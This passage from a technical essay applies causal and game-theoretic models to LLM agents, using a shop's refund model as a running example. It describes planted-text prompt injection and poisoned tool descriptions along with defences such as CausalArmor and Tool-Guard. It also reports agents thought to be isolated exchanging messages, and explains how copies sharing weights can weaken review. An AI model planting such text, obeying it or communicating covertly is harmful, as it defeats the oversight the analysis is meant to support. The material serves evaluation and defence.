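Here Tᵢ is the i-th request, Oᵢ is the crop that comes back, E is the cropping tool and f is the model, which produces both the requests and the answer. A request can affect the answer through the crop, and also directly, because the request stays in the context and can change the answer whatever the crop shows.

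Suppose the refund model has to search the shop's files before it decides, and a customer's file contains a photograph of the damage. A search by order number finds the photograph with probability 0.9, and a search by name with probability 0.5. The model then requests a refund with probability 0.9 if it has seen the photograph and 0.4 if it hasn't.

- Search by order number: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85
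- Search by name: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Since 72 per cent of requests lead to a payment, the chance of a payment is 0.612 after the first search and 0.468 after the second. The choice of search therefore changes the chance by 0.144, even though a search does not itself move money. An evaluator who varied the search but held the final output fixed would find no effect, because the search affects payment only through that output.

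Experiments with real models show the same kind of dependence. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers put one wrong but correctly formatted argument into an agent's first tool call, which raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. The intervention barely affected one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this doesn't show that the model copes well with wrong arguments, because the error can spread only if the call runs and the model ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. Errors can also take several steps to surface. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a median of 8.5 steps between a misread tool result and the visible failure, compared with 5 steps for a fact the agent made up, though these figures come from only 10 and 25 cases.

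The harness determines how a tool's result reaches the model, so the result and the text the model reads may need separate variables. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that operate a chemistry simulator whose reports can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. When the harness wrote long reports to files instead of placing them in the context, the agents computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) varies whether an error message appears in the tool result, in a note from the harness or in a new user turn. A harness layer that changed how errors were delivered helped agents recover from explicit errors on one benchmark and had no measurable effect on another.

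### Memory inside or outside the boundary

The context disappears when a task ends, unless the system stores part of it. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines memory as one of an agent's four modules, alongside perception, reasoning and action. The agent can write, update and delete notes, and read those that match a query. MiniMax's training setup instead treats everything outside the model as part of the environment.

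A causal model can place an agent's memory store outside or inside the agent, depending on the question. A developer who wants to know what one output does should put the store outside. Reading a note is then an observation, and writing one is an action whose effects may appear weeks later. Someone who asks how the whole system behaves over a year can put the store inside, which makes reading and writing part of the agent's own processing.

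Whether the memory store is inside or outside the agent affects whether the system counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Suppose a tool changes, and the model detects the failure and writes a note to the store. The note works like an updated tool description, except that the agent wrote it. If the store is outside the agent, the note is another input to the same decision rule, but if the store is inside, the note changes the rule.

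Who else can write to the memory store also matters. Yang and colleagues distinguish knowledge memory, such as a product database loaded in advance, from experience memory, the agent's record of its own actions and their results. A modeller could put the agent's log inside the agent's boundary and the product database outside. But if customers or other staff can edit the log, their edits would then look like changes in the agent's own rule, and the causal model would no longer show where outsiders influenced the agent.

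An engineer who tests the system repeatedly must decide whether to clear the store between runs. Suppose the model reads only its latest note. It requests a refund with probability 0.8 if the note records a refund and 0.2 if it records a refusal. Over many runs it requests refunds half the time, but successive runs have a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which multiplies the variance of the measured rate by (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4. A thousand runs without clearing the store therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 250 independent runs.

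*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) reports a case in which earlier notes may have influenced later choices in a similar way. Agents searched for formulas to rank stocks in five rounds on the same historical data. An agent with plain text memory chose the same final formula in every round and scored 4.191 each time. An agent that stored explanations with their conditions and evidence kept testing alternatives, and its score rose from 4.213 to 4.820. The two agents differed in their workflow as well as their notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. Rerunning a round with the notes deleted would test that effect more directly.

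### Planted text

An outsider who can write what the model reads can influence its decisions without changing the model itself. In the original refund example, when a customer isn't entitled to a refund, the model requests one with probability 0.1 if the retrieved text is clean and 0.9 if somebody planted that text in the shop's files.

P(Y = yes | do(K = clean)) = 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072

P(Y = yes | do(K = planted)) = 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648

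An outsider who writes K can therefore raise the chance of a payment by 0.576. Someone who could dictate the model's output could change that chance by 0.72, so the outsider has 80 per cent as much influence.

An outsider usually controls a document, not K itself. If the search returns the planted document in 30 per cent of cases, planting it raises the chance of a payment only to 0.7 × 0.072 + 0.3 × 0.648 = 0.245. As with outputs and tool calls, the effect depends on which variable counts as the outsider's action.

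The output D is still the model's decision variable, because the model's rule maps the text to an output. But the outsider who plants text may account for most of the variation in D. If the model requests refunds with probability 0.9 after planted text and 0.1 after clean text, and half of the retrieved passages are planted, it requests refunds half the time and D has a variance of 0.25. The difference between planted and clean text contributes 0.4² = 0.16 of that variance, or 64 per cent. If only a tenth of the passages are planted, the share falls to 39 per cent, although replacing clean text with planted text has the same effect on any one customer. The outsider's influence also depends on the model's rule, and would be zero if the model requested refunds with probability 0.1 after either text.

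*CausalArmor* (2026) uses this idea as a defence. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, the system removes one segment of the context at a time and measures how much support for the action drops. If an untrusted passage matters more than the user's request, the system cleans the passage. In the refund example, removing the planted text would lower the probability of a request from 0.9 to 0.1. But if two retrieved passages carry the same instruction, removing either one may change little, because the other remains.

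Tool descriptions are another way in. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, model an agent's choice and the update of its memory as

aₜ ~ π(mₜ, {d})

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, aₜ, yₜ₊₁)

where aₜ is the action, mₜ the memory, {d} the descriptions of all available tools and yₜ₊₁ the tool's result. An attacker changes some descriptions but leaves what the tools do unchanged. The attack succeeds if an action the attacker wants appears in the agent's plan and would not have appeared otherwise. A tool result enters the memory only after a call, but the descriptions are parents of every decision. A poisoned description can therefore make the agent misuse a different, harmless tool, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one.

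Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They poisoned about 40 per cent of the tools, choosing rarely used ones, and found that five existing defences only partly stopped the attack. Their own defence, Tool-Guard, checks each proposed call against the user's request and looks for arguments with no clear origin. If a call fails, the system moves its tool to a separate list and plans again, showing the model one list of descriptions at a time. This cuts the arrows from the descriptions on one list to the choice of tools on the other.

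With Tool-Guard, the attack succeeded in between 0.4 and 1.5 per cent of cases on average for the three models tested repeatedly. With GPT-4o, removing the separate lists and keeping only the checks left the attack success rate unchanged at 2.1 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks when it wasn't under attack, down from 72 to 56 per cent. The defence used about 45 per cent more tokens and took 3.7 times as long. Even with the defence running, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 62 per cent normally. These are older models, so the rates may differ for current ones.

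Even an accurate tool description can change what a model does. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions with and without access to a tool the questions don't require. Making the tool available reduced the share of questions answered across six models from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of trials. An evaluator who recorded only tool calls and their results would miss most of this effect.

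### Testing whether answers depend on tool results

Logs can't show whether an answer depends on a tool result, because a model may call a tool and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Wang and colleagues test this by returning a random crop of the image whenever the model asks for a specific crop. The table gives accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in images.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | With random crops |
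|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes and Thyme do about as well with the wrong crops as with the right ones. The other two do far worse than with no tool, partly because they lack the evidence and partly because they often detect that the crop is wrong and call the tool again. Mini-o3 reached its limit on tool calls in 84.8 per cent of runs. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. The intervention measures a total effect, which includes every later decision that the wrong crops cause.

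One experiment isolates the effect of a single crop by holding everything before it fixed, including the request, and comparing the model's preference for the correct option after the real crop and after a random one. This preference is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. For DeepEyes, the real crop raises it by 0.412 on average and a random crop by 0.359, so only 0.053 of the gain comes from what the crop shows and the rest comes from having made a call. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop adds almost nothing and the real one adds 0.2.

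Wang and colleagues then sort the runs into groups. In about 71 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and 73 per cent of DeepEyes's, either the model was nearly certain of the correct answer before its first call, or no crop moved it noticeably towards that answer. Only 8 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model, used the tool well, and these account for most of the gain in accuracy. That result follows partly from how the group is defined, since it includes only runs in which some crop moved the model towards the correct answer. The study covers only one tool, and it is limited to open models because the single-crop test requires the model's token probabilities.

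The effect of a changed result also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) gave agents questions that require several searches in a row. They changed one fact in the passages one search returned and let the agent carry on. In one case, the agent had to find the president of East Timor, and they replaced the country's name with an unrelated person's name. The agent searched further and reported that it couldn't find the president's name.

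| Search with the changed fact | Cases | Correct answer anyway | Repeated the changed fact | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| second | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| third | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

Agents can recover because the underlying documents stay correct and a later search may return the original fact. They therefore have fewer chances to recover after the third search, but the table doesn't prove that depth is the reason. The third row comes from only one of the two question sets. When Pothuru and colleagues used other faults, such as empty or outdated results, recovery was 82, 84 and 82 per cent at the three depths. They also had no control in which the agent resumed from unchanged passages, so the intervention may not have caused some of the failures.

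Dependence on a tool result isn't always desirable. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests 14 models with corrupted results from web searches, code execution and a sub-agent. The models adopted the corrupted content in more than a third of cases for each tool, and in 68 per cent of cases for web search. Some questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the wrong one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than receiving no evidence from its tools.

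Sometimes a model retrieves correct information but makes too little use of it, so an intervention on a record can reach the context and still have little effect on the answer. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tested six models on altered patient records that they could look up section by section. All six retrieved much the same information. Tool access raised the scores of five, to at most 0.273, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050.

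### Retrievers and recommenders that learn

So far the rule that produces K has stayed fixed. A shop could instead train its retriever to return passages that lead to high customer ratings. The retriever's rule would then adapt to changes in the language model and in customers' preferences. If the causal model includes the ratings, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms should label K as a decision and the ratings as its utility, which makes the retriever a separate agent.

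A learned component is easier to overlook when the analysis doesn't identify it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a content recommender. A user has an initial opinion H₁, and the system sees a model M of that opinion and recommends content D. The user then has opinion H₂, which may differ from H₁. A system rewarded for clicks could gain by making people's views more extreme, if that makes their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it instead for predicted clicks U, calculated from M and D. The ordinary graph then has no path from D through H₂ to U. Since an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, they concluded that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinion.

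Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the click predictor comes from. Suppose it learns from past users, who clicked on moderate content half the time. They clicked on extreme content 80 per cent of the time if it changed their views and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. If extreme content changed the views of 60 per cent of them, its predicted click probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is higher than the 0.5 for moderate content, so the system recommends it. If it changed the views of only 30 per cent, the prediction is 0.38 and the system recommends moderate content. The system's rule therefore depends on how recommendations change people, even though the calculation doesn't include the current user's new opinion.

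When the graph includes mechanism variables, which represent the rules that determine the ordinary variables, this dependence appears as a path from H̃₂ through Ũ to D̃. Kenton and colleagues read this path as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a predictor that doesn't learn from such data, in which case the arrow from H̃₂ to Ũ disappears. The ordinary graph is the same for both predictors, so it doesn't show which conclusion is right.

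They therefore propose that incentive analysis based on the ordinary graph is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. The recommender violates this condition because Ũ depends on H̃₂. Better experiments wouldn't fix the problem, because even a correct influence diagram cannot represent the arrow into Ũ. That arrow isn't terminal, since a predictor trained on past users would change with their behaviour even if nothing used its predictions. Kenton and colleagues' theorem allows such arrows, so their algorithms can return the correct influence diagram when one is present.

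Kenton and colleagues say the condition is often reasonable because it resembles the independence of causal mechanisms, which researchers commonly assume. But full independence also rules out arrows into decision rules, and their definition of an agent requires such arrows. A modeller who wants to study incentives has to let the decision rules depend on other mechanisms while keeping those mechanisms independent. Kenton and colleagues expect full independence to fail for sociological data and for data from reinforcement learning agents during training. They leave it to future work to extend incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms.

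The condition may hold for the refund agent over an afternoon but not over a year. Suppose the shop refills its search index every month with the previous month's cases, and the model requests refunds at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6r, where r is the share of refunds among the indexed cases. The rate settles at 0.5. If a new version of the model raises the 0.2 to 0.25, the rate is 0.55 in the first month. The extra refunds enter the index and lead to more, until the rate settles at 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. A graph that treats the retriever's rule as fixed gives the new version an effect of 5 percentage points, but the long-run effect is 12.5 points.

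## When other agents are part of the system

A retriever that a shop trains on customer ratings counts as a second agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because its rule adapts to the effects of its results. The same test applies to any service a language model calls. The modeller can treat the service as a chance variable if its rule stays the same whatever its outputs lead to, but if the rule adapts, a calculation that holds it fixed may give the wrong answer.

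### Tools and sub-agents

Suppose the support agent uses a calculator to add up the prices of damaged items. If the shop began paying customers twice the total, the calculator would still return the same total. Its rule doesn't depend on how its output is used, so the calculator is a chance variable.

Suppose the support agent also calls a service that ranks help articles. The service tries different orders on different customers and keeps the ones that get the most clicks. If customers start to prefer videos, it will move videos up the list. To check that it adapts because of the clicks its rankings get, the shop could shuffle every list before customers see it. The ranking would then have no effect on clicks, so nothing would lead the service to follow a further change in taste. The ranking is therefore a decision, with clicks as its utility. A service that only predicts clicks from logs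 would fail this check, like the click predictor in the recommender example.

A tool can also be another language-model agent. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a pattern in which an outer agent calls an inner agent as if it were an ordinary function. The inner agent has its own instructions and tools and may run on a different model. It receives only what the outer agent puts into the call and returns only its final answer. In a causal graph, the customer's message therefore has no direct arrow to the inner agent's decisions. The inner agent's intermediate steps affect the outer agent only through the answer, so the outer agent can't observe, for example, how many records the inner agent checked.

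The inner agent has a function-like interface, but whether to model it as a chance variable also depends on whether its rule adapts during the period in question. If its weights, instructions and memory stay the same, it is a frozen policy, and a chance variable is usually enough. If its developers retrain it every month on whether callers accepted its answers, its rule adapts from month to month. A shop could then treat it as a chance variable when predicting today's refunds and as an agent when planning next year's budget.

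### Strategic relevance

When a model contains two agents, one agent's best decision rule may depend on the other's. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) calls a decision D′ strategically relevant to D if an agent has to consider the rule at D′ to choose a good rule at D. It also gives a test for this that needs only the graph.

We can apply the test to the refund example by treating the second agent, the reviewer, as an agent with a goal. The reviewer's verdict V becomes a decision. The reviewer's utility W is 1 for a payment to a customer with a damaged item, −2 for a payment to anyone else, and 0 if no payment goes out. We assume that messages are truthful, so C shows whether the item is damaged. W then has arrows from both C and Y.

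The test adds a new parent to D that stands for the model's decision rule, then checks whether this variable could carry further information about W once the reviewer's verdict and everything the reviewer observes are known. It can if the reviewer sees only the call X. A refund call may mean that the item is damaged or that the model is generous, and a reviewer that knows the model's rule can weigh these explanations better. If the reviewer also reads the message, it already knows whether the item is damaged, and knowing the model's rule gives it no further information.

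Suppose half of all items are damaged, and the model requests refunds for 80 per cent of the damaged items and 20 per cent of the rest. Then 80 per cent of calls are justified, and a payment is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the reviewer on average, so the reviewer should approve every call. If the model requests a refund for every item, only half the calls are justified. A payment is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the reviewer should reject every call. In both cases, a reviewer who reads the messages should approve calls for damaged items and reject the others.

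In the other direction, the reviewer's rule is relevant to the model whenever the model's utility depends on payments. If the reviewer sees only the call, each rule depends on the other, and the modeller must solve for both at once. If the reviewer reads the message, she can find the reviewer's best rule first and then the model's. Koller and Milch use the same idea to break large games into smaller ones that can be solved in sequence, which can greatly reduce the computation needed.

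Kenton and colleagues connect this test to their experiments by proving that, under their theorem's assumptions, an arrow runs from a variable's mechanism to an agent's decision rule exactly when the variable is relevant under an extended version of the graphical test. A modeller can use this result to check a diagram. If the reviewer reacts to changes in the model's rule even though that rule is irrelevant according to the diagram, either the diagram is wrong or the reviewer isn't behaving as the theorem assumes.

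### Forcing an output and changing a rule

The figure of 0.72 for a forced refund output assumes that the reviewer has already settled on its rule. Forcing one output doesn't change that rule.

Suppose the shop instead sets the model's rule to "always request a refund" and tells the reviewer. Suppose also that the reviewer sees only the call and approves calls at a rate equal to the share it believes to be justified. Under the model's usual rule that share is 80 per cent, which matches the original approval rate. Once the model requests refunds for everyone, the share is 50 per cent, and the reviewer approves only half:

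P(Y = yes | do(D = refund)) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

P(Y = yes | do(D̃ = always refund)) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the first line is a post-policy intervention and the second is a pre-policy intervention. They point out that the two differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of events. If the shop changed the model's rule without telling the reviewer, the figure would stay at 0.72 until the reviewer found out.

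A reviewer who approves in proportion to its beliefs isn't maximising its utility. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by letting the modeller specify how each agent chooses its rule. The result depends heavily on that specification, as the table shows for a randomly chosen customer.

| How the reviewer decides | Payment after one forced refund output | Payment if the model always requests refunds and the reviewer knows |
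|---|---|---|
| approves 80 per cent of calls, whatever the model does | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| approves the share of calls it believes justified | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| sees only the call and maximises W | 0.9 | 0 |
| reads the message and approves only damaged items | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last row shows that the shop's logs can make a reviewer with a fixed rule look like one who adapts. A reviewer who approves refunds only for damaged items approves 80 per cent of calls under the model's usual rule. If the model starts to request refunds for everyone, this reviewer's approval rate falls to 50 per cent, just as it does for the reviewer who adapts. The shop can tell the two apart by forcing refund outputs for a few randomly chosen customers while the model otherwise keeps its usual rule. About 72 per cent of these outputs will lead to payments if the reviewer sees only the call, and about 45 per cent if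 the reviewer reads the message.

A game can also have several equilibria, so one intervention may have several possible effects. In Hammond and colleagues' job market, a worker who is forced to go to university has an expected payoff of 3.5 in the equilibrium described earlier. In another equilibrium, nobody chooses to go to university, and the firm would reject anyone who did. A worker who is forced to go then pays for the degree but gets no job, and has an expected payoff of −1.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a question about an intervention as a set of results, one for each equilibrium.

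The lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, which does not happen in any equilibrium of the original game. The model therefore gives no answer to what we should expect after observing that rule, although the effect of imposing it is well defined.

### Interventions that only some agents see

Hammond and colleagues assume that either every agent knows about an intervention before choosing its rule or none does. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, drop this assumption and let each agent know about any subset of the interventions.

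They build every intervention from four basic operations: changing how a variable depends on its parents, changing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They then prove that these operations can always be ordered so that each agent chooses its rule when the game matches that agent's beliefs. To find the outcome, the modeller solves the current version of the game, freezes the rules of the agents who learn nothing further, makes the next change and repeats. The framework represents an agent with false information by undoing an earlier change in the sequence.

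Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers are payoffs to Alice and Bob, with each year in prison counting as −1.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total. Suppose somebody now tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Alice now sees a game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, while Bob sees the original game and defects. If Alice picks between her two equilibrium actions by tossing a coin, the expected total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years, half a year more than without the promise. The result is the same whether the promise is true or a lie, because Bob defects either way and nobody receives the reward.

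In the refund example, suppose a payment is worth 1 to the model and a voucher, which it can also send, is worth 0.6. A refund request is normally worth 0.72, so the model requests refunds. If the reviewer starts to approve only half of all calls, a request is worth 0.45. The model will switch to vouchers and get 0.6 if it learns of the change and adapts; otherwise it will keep requesting refunds and get 0.45. To predict the effect of the stricter review, the shop has to know both what the reviewer does and what the model can find out.

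### Hidden, merged and overlooked agents

Kenton and colleagues describe three systems whose agents are easy to misidentify. One is the actor-critic design mentioned earlier, in which an actor follows a critic's predictions of reward. In a one-step version, the actor's action affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)².

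Suppose the critic estimates the value of a refund request at 0.72 and of a voucher at 0.75, so the actor sends vouchers. An engineer then repairs the parser, which raises the value of a refund request to 0.792. The critic revises its estimate, and the actor switches to refunds. If an experimenter makes the same repair but holds the critic's estimates at their old values, the actor keeps sending vouchers. The mechanism for the state therefore has an arrow to the critic's rule but not to the actor's rule, which it affects only through the critic.

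If a modeller draws the actor as a chance variable, no directed path from the critic's output to the critic's utility passes through S or R, so the system wrongly appears to have no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues report that Christiano had raised this diagram as a reason to doubt incentive analysis in general.

A diagram with two agents corrects the labels but still doesn't show the missing incentive, because the existing definition of that incentive applies only to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say a new definition would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, which is related to the question of what a group of agents can control.

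The critic is a predictor, like the click predictor that failed the test for agency. It counts as an agent here because the diagram includes its prediction error as a variable that its output affects. If a modeller left the error out, the model would no longer show why the critic adapts.

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a goal that the human knows and the robot has to infer from the human's actions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds the right arrows between mechanisms, but it groups decisions by the utilities they serve. Since there is only one utility, it assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent.

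This error matters because two agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose a support agent and a sub-agent are both rewarded for the customer's rating, and the support agent reports damage in either a short code or a detailed one. The rating is 2 if both use the detailed code, 1 if both use the short code, and 0 if they use different codes. A single agent in charge of both would choose the detailed code, but two separate agents can keep using the short one because neither gains by switching alone.

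Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible repair, which they leave to future work: requiring each agent to have sufficient recall, meaning that the arrows between its own decision rules don't form a loop. In the code example, the best way for the support agent to write depends on how the sub-agent reads, and the best way for the sub-agent to read depends on how the support agent writes. These dependencies form a loop, so a procedure that required sufficient recall would treat the two as separate agents.

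The remaining case is a game in which an agent's rule affects its utility but its individual actions don't, like the supplier whose reputation determines its orders. Suppose the support agent gives a reason with each refund call. The reviewer can't check individual reasons, but it knows how often they are accurate and approves calls at that rate. If 80 per cent of the reasons are accurate, a request leads to a payment with probability 0.72. If the model raises its accuracy to 95 per cent, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. But replacing one false reason with a true one doesn't change that customer's chance of a payment.

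The procedure misses this kind of agent because it assumes that each agent chooses its best rule while treating the other agents' rules as fixed. If the reviewer's rule is fixed, accurate and inaccurate reasons are equally good for the model, so the model has no incentive to respond to anything. Kenton and colleagues ask which agents learn to exploit the influence of their own rules. Langlois and Everitt's experiments suggest that the training method matters, since only their evolution strategy learned to account for a supervisor who tested its policy in advance.

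An agent can use this kind of influence deliberately if it can commit to a rule in advance. In an example that Mishra and colleagues take from earlier work, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. T is better for the leader than B whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B before the game begins, the follower's best reply is R, and the leader gets 3. Mishra and colleagues represent the commitment as an intervention on the leader's mechanism variable. Intervening on the leader's action would not have this effect if the follower learned about it too late to respond.

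### Copies of one model

Developers often run several copies of one language model, for example one as a support agent and another as its reviewer. The copies have separate outputs but share the same weights, so updating the weights changes the decision rules of both. Overwriting one copy's output doesn't change the other's decision rule.

An experimenter would therefore find that the two rules change together, but this doesn't show that either copy is adapting to the other. The link would remain even if neither output had any effect, as with the parser and the payment service that share a code library. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives each variable its own mechanism, so a modeller can't draw one mechanism for both copies and has to represent the link between the rules another way.

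Shared weights matter most when one copy is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly requests refunds for 10 per cent of customers who aren't entitled to one, and a copy that reads the same messages wrongly approves 10 per cent of such calls. If the errors are independent, the share of these customers who are paid is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, or 9 in 1,000. If the same messages mislead both copies, the share is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 90 in 1,000. An engineer who forces refund outputs for randomly chosen customers from this group will see 9 per cent paid in both cases, because the forced output breaks the link between the requester's mistakes and the reviewer's. She has to look at the model's own mistaken requests to see that the review isn't catching them.

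Copies also raise an old question in decision theory. Suppose Alice and Bob in the Prisoner's Dilemma are copies of one model with the same prompt, and each cares only about its own prison sentence. Causal decision theory treats Alice's choice as an intervention on her output, which leaves Bob's output unchanged. Defecting then shortens her sentence by one year if Bob cooperates and by three if he defects, so under this theory she should defect.

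A policy-based answer, such as that of functional decision theory, treats her choice as fixing the rule that both copies follow. If the rule is to cooperate with probability p, and the copies randomise independently, Alice's expected payoff is

−p² − 5p(1 − p) − 2(1 − p)² = 2p² − p − 2

This is −2 if they always defect and −1 if they always cooperate, which is the best possible value. She should therefore cooperate.

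Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence about Bob's, so whether she should cooperate depends on how similar the copies are. If they make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is, her expected payoff is −m − 5(1 − m) from cooperating and −2m from defecting. Cooperating is better if m is greater than 5/6. Two copies with different prompts could easily match less often than that.

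*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) criticises the causal method. It accepts that treating an action as a single node may be a useful shortcut in practice, but doubts that this identifies the best action and considers the method unsatisfactory even when the graph is adequate. The case for the policy-based answer is clearest when Alice and Bob are deterministic copies with identical inputs. Alice could then defect while Bob cooperates only if the same computation gave two different results.

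Defenders of the causal answer can reply that Alice's output has no effect on Bob's. They can also accept that a developer who cares about both copies should build them to cooperate, because the developer's decision affects both. On this view, which rule is best to install and which action is best for a copy that is already running are separate questions, whereas on the policy-based view they have the same answer.

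Mechanism variables make the disagreement between decision theories precise, because the modeller can represent a choice as an intervention on either a decision or the rule behind it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses such models to distinguish causal, evidential and functional decision theory and to build a taxonomy of such theories.

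Most engineering questions can be answered without settling the dispute. Overwriting one copy's output is an intervention on that output, and replacing the weights is an intervention on every rule they determine. The dispute matters when someone has to predict or design how a copy reasons about other copies. For instance, if a support agent and its reviewer both reason in the policy-based way, they might coordinate without exchanging messages, and a modeller who treated their choices as independent would not expect this.

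### Connections missing from the graph

These calculations assume that the graph includes every route by which one agent can affect another. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents assumed to be isolated had exchanged messages, so the assumed graph was missing arrows between them.

Experiments can find such arrows only if they use the route in question. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study systems made of separate modules, such as a payment service and a shipping service. They consider a procedure that accepts a link once a change in one module has produced a detectable response in another. Let q be the lowest probability that a trial makes the relevant change, r the lowest probability that the experimenter detects the response, and E the number of real links. To find all of them with probability at least 1 − δ,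 it is enough to run

N ≥ log(E/δ) / (q × r)

trials per link. For six links, a 5 per cent chance of missing any, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives log(120)/0.05, or 96 trials per link. If no trial ever uses a route, q is zero and no number of trials is enough.

The guarantee covers missed links but not false ones, and it assumes that trials are independent. Song and Cai also treat each module's mechanism as fixed. An agent that found a new way to send messages halfway through the tests would violate this assumption, and the earlier trials would not have tested the new route. An evaluator checking that two agents are isolated therefore has to change what one does, look for a response in the other, and repeat the test after either agent gets new tools or permissions.

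## What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

A request from the language model raises the chance of a refund from 0 to 0.72, so the model influences payments. It can't guarantee a refund, because the harness may lose the request or the reviewer may reject the call. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised a framework for describing such guarantees. It specifies the options open to an agent, the options open to its environment, and the result of each combination, without using probabilities or causal arrows.

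### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a possible world a · e. We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. In the usual table for Newcomb's problem, for example, the rows are the player's two choices and the columns are the possible contents of the opaque box. A column may stand for another agent's choice or just for a way things could turn out.

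An outcome, such as "the customer gets a refund", is a set S of possible worlds. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, an earlier talk with the same title, defines three abilities:

- An agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S: ∃a ∀e, a · e ∈ S.
- It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S: ∃a ∀e, a · e ∉ S.
- It controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

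A single option has to work in every column. It isn't enough that each column has some option that would work there.

In Garrabrant's example, the weather is either rainy or sunny, and an agent either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. If the agent chooses without seeing the weather, it controls whether it has an umbrella. If it sees the weather first, its options are four policies, such as "take the umbrella only if it rains", and it also controls whether its choice suits the weather. Similarly, a refund model that reads truthful messages can ensure that nobody with an undamaged item gets a refund from it, by requesting refunds only for damaged items.

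### The refund as a table

The agent here is the language model, which can either request a refund or refuse. Each column combines what the harness would do with a request and what the reviewer would do with a call.

| | delivered, approved | delivered, rejected | lost, reviewer would approve | lost, reviewer would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | paid | unpaid | unpaid | unpaid |
| refuse | unpaid | unpaid | unpaid | unpaid |

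The second row contains no payment, so the model can prevent a refund. Neither row contains only payments, so the model can't ensure a refund. It therefore doesn't control refunds.

The last three columns are identical. Garrabrant and colleagues merge duplicate columns and duplicate rows in an operation called biextensional collapse. Two options that have the same result in every environment therefore count as one act. For example, two wordings of a refund request share a row if the harness always treats them alike, but not if it sometimes accepts one and loses the other.

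Now treat the model and the reviewer as one agent. It has four options, since it chooses both an output and a verdict, and the environment decides only whether the harness delivers the request. A payment is possible only if the agent both requests and approves, so the other three rows are identical and collapse into one:

| | harness delivers | harness loses the request |
|---|---|---|
| request and approve | paid | unpaid |
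| anything else | unpaid | unpaid |

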